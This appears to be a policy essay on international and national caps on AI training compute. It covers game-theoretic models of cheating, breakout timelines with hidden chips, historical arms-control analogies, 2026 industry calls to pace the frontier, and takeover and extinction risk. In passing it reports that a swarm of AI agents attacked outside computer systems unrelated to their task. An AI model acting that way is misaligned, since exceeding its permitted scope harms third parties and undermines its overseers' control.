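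The latest evidence suggests the gap has stopped closing. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) places Moonshot's newest model 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns of a lag of up to nine months. A lag of six to nine months seems a fair estimate for late 2026.

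Chinese developers' lag is small for such a large shortage of compute. Frontier training compute has grown fivefold a year, so a developer with a seventh of its rivals' compute would trail by about 15 months if compute were all that mattered. Chinese developers seem to have made up roughly half of the shortage by other means, although national totals are a poor guide to the size of individual training runs.

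Better methods are only one of those means. Chinese developers could also learn from stronger American models by distilling them or studying published work. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the reasons the gap may widen. Competition within China probably helped too. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American leaders.

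Causes other than the chip shortage may have widened the gap. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they would probably have bought less compute even in an open market. Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want AI as a practical tool and are not aiming for AGI (Chan 2026). If so, some of the lag reflects different goals.

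The Chinese case shows that capable researchers can make up for much of the compute they lack while they have a stronger model to learn from. Under a common cap, they would eventually have no such model. The case does not show that rivals would race just as hard under a cap, because export controls left the rewards for building more powerful AI intact and gave China an extra reason to pursue them. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the controls themselves fueled an arms race, prompting China to restrict exports of critical minerals and rebuild its chip industry.

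### Battleships, missiles and fishing boats

Governments have capped a single input to a rivalry before, with very different results.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. It also limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. Most cruisers built in the years before the treaty were about half that size. The navies now built up to the limit, and together they ordered more than fifty eight-inch cruisers before the treaty expired at the end of 1936. A conference on cruiser numbers failed in 1927, and Britain, the United States and Japan did not agree on a cap until 1930.

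Even so, total naval competition fell for about a decade. The five powers scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships, and Japan's naval spending had roughly halved by the mid-1920s. Governments short of money after the First World War would have made some of these cuts anyway. But a cruiser cost much less than a battleship and could not defeat one, so the race to build cruisers was smaller than the battleship race it replaced.

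SALT I, the 1972 American-Soviet agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines but did not limit warheads. The United States had already begun to put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. Between 1972 and 1979, the American strategic arsenal grew from roughly 5,700 warheads to 9,200, and the Soviet one from about 2,500 to 5,000.

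The number of launchers stopped growing, but the two sides kept competing in destructive power. In one respect this competition became more dangerous, because a missile with several warheads could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gave each side more to gain by striking first. A second treaty signed on the same day worked better. It limited each country to two missile defence sites, and neither side found another way to build a national shield.

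In fishing, caps sometimes made the rivalry worse. Canada limited the number of salmon boats in British Columbia from 1969. Owners replaced small boats with larger, better-equipped ones, so the fleet's catching power grew while the number of boats fell. Off Alaska, regulators protected halibut by shortening the season. Crews bought more boats and equipment to catch as much as possible before it closed, and by the early 1990s the season in the main areas had shrunk from several months to two or three days a year.

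The halibut race ended in 1995, when American regulators gave each boat owner a fixed share of the total catch. The earlier rules had limited fishing effort but still rewarded speed. With fixed shares, nobody could gain by fishing faster, and the season returned to about eight months.

Improving algorithmic efficiency is like putting more warheads on each missile, since both get more out of each unit of the capped input. Algorithmic efficiency also grows much faster than fishing technology, which typically adds a few percent a year to a boat's catching power. Fishery regulators can offset that gain by shortening the season, but offsetting even a fairly low estimate of algorithmic progress would require cutting a compute cap by two-thirds every year. The naval result, a smaller race for a lesser prize, is therefore most likely if a cap comes with limits on research or if the gains from better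 methods depend heavily on scale.

### Which rivalry is safer

Competition on price, speed and reliability is the easiest kind to welcome. Under a cap, a company could win customers with a model that costs less to run or makes fewer mistakes, and scarce compute seems to encourage this. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests than the American model closest to it in price and ability, with results ranging from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. However, a method that makes a model cheaper to run also lets its owner run more copies or have each one reason for longer.

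Companies might compete on safety. If every legal model had similar abilities, a hospital or bank could choose the one least likely to leak data or exceed its instructions. Buyers have good reason to pay for protection against harm to themselves, but much less reason to pay to prevent a catastrophe that would fall mostly on other people. This market would therefore improve everyday reliability more than it reduced the largest risks. Governments could strengthen the incentive to compete on safety by buying only from developers that pass independent tests.

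Competition for researchers is partly harmless because it mostly raises salaries. There are few top researchers and training more takes years, so two companies can both double their spending on labour and each end up with the same number of people as before. But if AI systems can do the researchers' work, companies can add labour by using more chips.

Competition over chip stockpiles is more worrying. Under a cap on single training runs, a company with more chips can still run more experiments and more AI researchers, and let its models reason for longer. Companies that compete for chips also compete for electricity, and Chinese companies need more of it for the same result because their chips are less efficient. A large stockpile would also let its owner exceed the cap quickly if the agreement failed, so rivals could not treat the stockpile as purely commercial.

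A cap would probably increase secrecy and theft. Suppose a company discovers a method that triples algorithmic efficiency. Without a cap, a rival can match it by using three times as much compute. A rival already at the cap isn't allowed to do that, so it has to find the method itself, hire someone who knows it or steal it. The cap therefore makes the secret worth more to both its owner and a thief, and a training method is far easier to steal than a warehouse of chips. Secrecy also makes it harder for inspectors and rivals to judge how capable the permitted models have become. The Cairo Review warns that US competition with China is already pushing leading developers towards closed development, which leaves other governments unable to tell how close anyone is to AGI.

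Chinese companies have released many of their best models openly. A company that is behind gains customers and outside help from openness and has less to lose, so a cap that brought rivals closer together could make some of them more open. That would reduce the advantage of a private discovery, but it would also spread better methods to everyone who owned chips, which would weaken the cap faster. Competition in algorithmic research is therefore the most dangerous form the race could take, whether companies publish their discoveries or hide them.

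## Cheating, unilateral caps and the end of a cap

A cap that works makes cheating more valuable, because a developer that secretly trains a much larger model while everyone else complies has no competition for the gains that model makes possible. In the Tullock contest for a prize of 100, if a cap puts 80 out of legal reach, each of two compliant rivals competing for the remaining 20 expects a net gain of only 5. A lone cheat could take the whole 80, minus the cost of training the model and hiding it.

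### The choice to comply or cheat

Let G be what a cheat gains by finishing a forbidden run, L what it loses if caught, and p the chance that others catch it in time to stop it. Leaving out the cost of the run, cheating pays on average when:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

Inspectors therefore deter a cheat only if p is higher than G / (G + L). For a gain of 80, the answer depends heavily on the penalty:

| Loss if caught | Chance of being caught that deters cheating |
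|---|---|
| 20 | 80% |
| 80 | 50% |
| 320 | 20% |

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is fairly optimistic about enforcement inside one country because a government can impose heavy losses on a company and its managers. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) Great powers have less to fear from one another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that they could not switch off each other's AI infrastructure, and expects damage to the violator's reputation to be the main penalty. An agreement between such states has to rely on a high chance of detection, a small gain from cheating, or both.

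Every extra month of the secret run gives others another chance to notice it. If the risk of exposure is 5 percent a month, it reaches 39 percent over nine and a half months. With a loss of 320, a one-month run is a good bet but the longer run is not.

### How long a breakout takes

A cheat with its chips, code and data ready needs this long to finish a forbidden run:

T = C / (n × s × a)

Here C is the compute the run would take with the methods available when the cap began, n is the number of chips, s is the useful speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and a is the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since then. Ten thousand hidden H100-equivalents running at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second each have a combined speed of 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so they need 25 million seconds, or about 290 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. Once methods are ten times as efficient, the same chips can train an equally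 capable model in 29 days.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time for the same result after a tenfold algorithmic gain | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 290 days | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 3 days | 7 hours | 29 days |

These times leave out failed runs and post-training, so a real project would take longer. But a cheat can shorten its exposure by keeping its chips hidden and waiting for more efficient training methods. A tenfold gain in efficiency takes about two years if efficiency triples annually, and one year if it grows tenfold annually.

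A cheat's gain depends on which models already exist. A run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundred times MIRI's proposed limit, but only about a tenth of what OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, a model the company could keep under MIRI's draft. A small hidden cluster therefore becomes dangerous mainly when combined with better algorithms. With today's methods, the 290-day run would leave the cheat behind OpenAI. After a tenfold algorithmic gain, a run of the same length would roughly match GPT-6 Astra, and after a hundredfold gain it would go well beyond it.

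Carlsmith makes a similar calculation for a group that ignores a pause. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a group with a tenth of the paused leader's compute would reach the leader's level in a little over two years, and a group with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. Both estimates depend on research continuing at its past pace.

### How rivals can respond

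Suppose inspectors find the hidden site 200 days into its 290-day run. A rival with a million declared H100s could do the same computation in three days if it had the code and data ready. The cheat would have taken a large risk without gaining a lead, so large declared stocks of chips discourage small secret projects.

The same chip stocks also make it easy to leave an agreement openly. A state that expelled the inspectors could use its own million chips to perform 10^27 FLOP in 29 days. If the connections between chips were slow, engineers would have to rewire the data centers first, which would delay both the departing state and an honest party responding to a cheat.

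If nobody notices the run until it ends, the cheat's gain depends on how long it stays ahead. If the 80 would come in evenly over five years but a rival catches up after three months, the cheat gains 4. With a loss of 20 if caught, a 17 percent chance of detection is then enough to deter it. This reasoning fails if the new model gives its owner a decisive advantage within those three months.

Carlsmith thinks parties may have to back up an agreement with the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes. They could even place approved data centers where other parties could attack them. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have suggested that states might restrain each other through sabotage, without a treaty. Carlsmith calls such a regime dangerously unstable, partly because it works only as long as nobody develops a good defense.

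### When a cheat endangers itself

The calculations so far treat a more powerful model as a pure gain to its owner. Carlsmith points out that if the model might kill everyone, a country could prefer to hold back as long as its rival does. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if the country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes.

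To turn these chances into payoffs, suppose a country assigns a value of 100 to a world it leads, 70 to a shared world, 40 to a world its rival leads and 0 to extinction. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to be first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 63 | 16 |
| Country rushes | 50 | 33 |

Here, rushing is better only if the rival rushes too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would be better whatever the rival did. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. With these payoffs, a country does best to hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 57 percent likely to do the same. Inspections can give it that confidence, even if they would not catch every violation.

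The result depends on what governments believe. A government that put the risk from its own superintelligence at 20 percent would expect a payoff of 80 from rushing alone, and would cheat even if it were certain its rival was complying. Carlsmith accepts that some actors may think this way, and that they might not want an agreement in the first place.

### A cap in one country

A government could cap its own developers unilaterally. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. These estimates imply that Chinese developers would advance at between a third and two-thirds of their present pace. They would slow down because they learn from American models through distillation and use methods that Americans discovered. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would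 catch up in six months, which allows for little or no slowdown.

The AI Futures Project also argues that racing may not protect the American lead. American companies cannot yet stop a determined state from stealing their models, so China could obtain superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If American companies improved their security while they slowed down, the United States might end up further ahead at the level of capability that matters most. The group gives an illustrative case in which American rules lower the chance of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. If Chinese dominance looked imminent, American companies could speed up again.

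An American cap would reduce the country's lead less than a halt would, because American developers could keep improving their methods, but the effect would depend heavily on the cap's level. Chinese developers have already trained models above 10^24 FLOP, so a cap at that level would let them pull ahead with each new model. A cap at 10^27 FLOP would be harder for China to exceed, since Huawei's Horinger site would need nearly a year for one training run of that size.

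The estimate of a year is the weakest part of this case, because nobody has seen how Chinese companies would perform without an American frontier to follow. They may copy now because it is cheap, and might do more original work if they had to.

A unilateral cap also does little to shrink the prize for the other side. If only one rival in the Tullock contest has to limit its spending, to 5, and the prize stays at 100, the other rival's best response is to spend 17 instead of 25. It then wins 78 percent of the time. Its average net gain rises from 25 to 60, while the capped side's falls from 25 to 17. The race slows, but the uncapped rival has a strong reason to refuse a common cap later unless it believes that the other side will start racing again.

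Opponents of a unilateral slowdown stress the danger of losing the lead. In a paper on competition with China, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and calls their advantage in compute the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. A cap on American developers would stop them from using that advantage in their largest training runs. Carlsmith thinks safety advocates have sometimes been too quick to dismiss the danger that an authoritarian state could gain permanent dominance.

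The AI Futures Project does not expect a national slowdown to be enough. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, Lifland would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

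### Calls for slower progress in 2026

Many of the people building frontier AI called for slower progress in 2026, but most did not ask for a cap on training compute. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for a limit on FLOP. CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other AI leaders supported pacing.

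Some signers wanted a mild slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes one of them, the policy writer Dean Ball, as wanting progress to slow temporarily to a rate still much faster than at the time. A hard cap well below the compute used to train existing models would be a very different policy.

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The September plan calls for limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", first among companies in democracies and then, if possible, with authoritarian governments. None of its three steps is a compute cap.

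In November, Amodei went further and proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. He does not name a cap on training compute, and he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises the reply to worries about China, which is that the United States has other ways to hold China back, including tighter chip controls, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

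The speed limit is a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has begun with 14. Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment.

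A wait of 90 days barely changes the commercial prize, lowering it from 100 to about 97 at a discount rate of 10 percent a year. The wait could matter more if AI research moved so fast that rivals caught up within weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants development to stop and finds a wait of 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if a dangerous system were six generations away, six such waits would add only 84 days.

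Hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present the limits as a way to keep humanity in control while companies keep building smarter AI. The limits would apply to capability rather than compute, and could rise as safety measures and human abilities improve. If they bound everyone, they could directly shrink the prize for winning the race, but rivals who expected them to rise soon would still prepare for the next level.

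OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to share a measure called perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so a lower number means better prediction. It falls as training compute rises and as pretraining methods improve. A minimum perplexity would therefore act somewhat like a cap on effective compute, and regulators would not need to guess how fast algorithms were improving.

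The measure has serious gaps. Pachocki himself admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses much of the gain from longer reasoning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). OpenAI's published figures also come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them. The proposal does not explain who would enforce the limits. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) dismisses it as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

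In America's AI Action Plan, which David Sacks signed in July 2025 as the president's AI adviser, the White House describes a race for global dominance that the United States must win and calls for fewer restrictions on developers. A cap on American companies would conflict with both aims. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence sets no limit on training compute either.

Carlsmith comes closer to endorsing a cap than Amodei or Altman, but doesn't propose a figure. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could control compute well enough to be reasonably confident, for at least a few years, that nobody was building AI that could end the world. The coalition could tighten its compute limits as algorithms improved. Carlsmith doubts this could last for decades, because states would struggle to prove to one another that they had no secret research programmes, and surveillance thorough enough to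 settle the matter would itself be frightening.

### Chips that pile up under a cap

Developers can keep buying chips while a cap limits how many they may use in one training run. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if the rules allowed it. A cap leads to faster progress later only if it ends suddenly or someone evades it, and developers can then make up most of the progress they lost.

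Suppose a cap of 10^27 FLOP lasts three years, and the largest developer triples its stock of chips every year, as the world did in 2025. When the cap ends, that developer can train with 27 times as much compute in the same number of days. At the fivefold yearly growth seen since 2020, that increase would have taken about two years. Better algorithms add less to the jump, because developers will already have used them in the models they trained under the cap, except for methods that work only at large scale.

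Without a cap, training compute would have grown 125-fold over those three years, so developers would still be behind where they might have been. The danger is that governments and safety researchers would have only months to adapt to an advance that would otherwise have arrived over two years.

History offers little evidence that this happens. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?* finds no examples, though a later comment on the post reports a possible case in the tonnage of the US Navy, and perhaps Italy's, after the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s. The other great powers' tonnage shows no such jump. Naval rearmament is an imperfect comparison, since the approach of war gave governments a new reason to build ships. Chips already in a data center could also be put to use much faster than a shipyard could build ships.

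Rivals who expect a cap to end change their behaviour long before it does. If they are sure that it will end in five years, the 80 that the cap removes from the prize is worth about 47 today at a discount of 10 percent a year. The whole prize is then worth 67 and each side spends 17, compared with 25 without a cap and 5 under a permanent one. Most of that spending would go on things the cap permits, such as chips and research. If the rivals see only an even chance that the cap will end, each spends 11.

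Regulators could reduce the jump by raising the cap gradually. If they tripled it every six months, the 27-fold increase would take a year and a half. They could also limit the number of chips, although that would restrict ordinary AI services. Neither measure would help if the agreement collapsed.

The AI Futures Project argues that compute left unused under an international agreement could fuel a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolved. Its *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten each side with the loss of its chips if the agreement broke down. A state could then no longer expect to leave the agreement and start a huge training run the next day. The group considers this measure less important for a national slowdown, which would be shorter and leave less compute unused.

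Destroying the declared chips would make any hidden ones far more valuable. A state with 10,000 secret H100s is a minor threat to a rival with a million, but it might have the world's most powerful AI cluster once both sides had lost their declared chips. The threat of destruction therefore deters open withdrawal much better than it deters secret cheating, and each side would need to be confident that the other had few hidden chips. A false alarm could also lead to the destruction of very expensive equipment and bring two nuclear powers close to war.

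### Conditions for raising or ending the cap

Finke's study assumes that NATO members and China have signed a cap on training compute and that some weaker states have not. It distinguishes a relaxation condition, which allows a higher cap, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke surveyed defines when its goal has been met. They mostly set out how long they last and how a dissatisfied state can leave.

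Finke rates possible conditions by how well they track the real risk, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully:

| Condition for relaxing the cap | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Preserves sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
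| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A record free of incidents is weak evidence about the safety of models nobody has built yet, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Progress in safety fits the purpose of a cap best, but experts disagree about what would count as enough. A panel could require a system that withstands determined efforts to make it produce harmful output, or one whose internal workings researchers can fully explain. Companies would then have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of the test rather than its purpose, as they would with a capability test.

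Finke recommends starting the cap before the parties have agreed on conditions for relaxing it. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties could not agree on them by then, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. This gives researchers time to work out better conditions, but it also gives any party that wants to resume racing a date to prepare for. A rule that kept the cap in place until the parties agreed to change it would weaken the incentive to prepare, but it would also make some states less willing to sign.

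Very strict conditions for lifting a cap also have a downside. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. If safe superintelligence could remove these risks, another year of delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to meet that threshold easily, but waiting for a formal proof of safety might not.

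Approving larger runs could also help governments that cheat. To judge whether a new model would be safe, an international body might need to see its developer's most valuable methods. A rival government might obtain those methods through its staff on that body and then use them on hidden chips. Carlsmith regards this as a serious obstacle to any agreement that lets development continue in stages. Within one country, a regulator with no AI project of its own can examine such secrets more safely.

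Finke would let a state withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events, mainly in case a country outside the agreement came close to building frontier AI. Four months is the fastest that anyone has built a frontier data center so far. If no outsider had a realistic chance of doing so, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. The notice would give the remaining parties time to prepare their own chips, but a state that already had a million H100s could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP about a month after its notice expired. Inspectors would need to stay until the last day of the notice period to make sure it had not started early.
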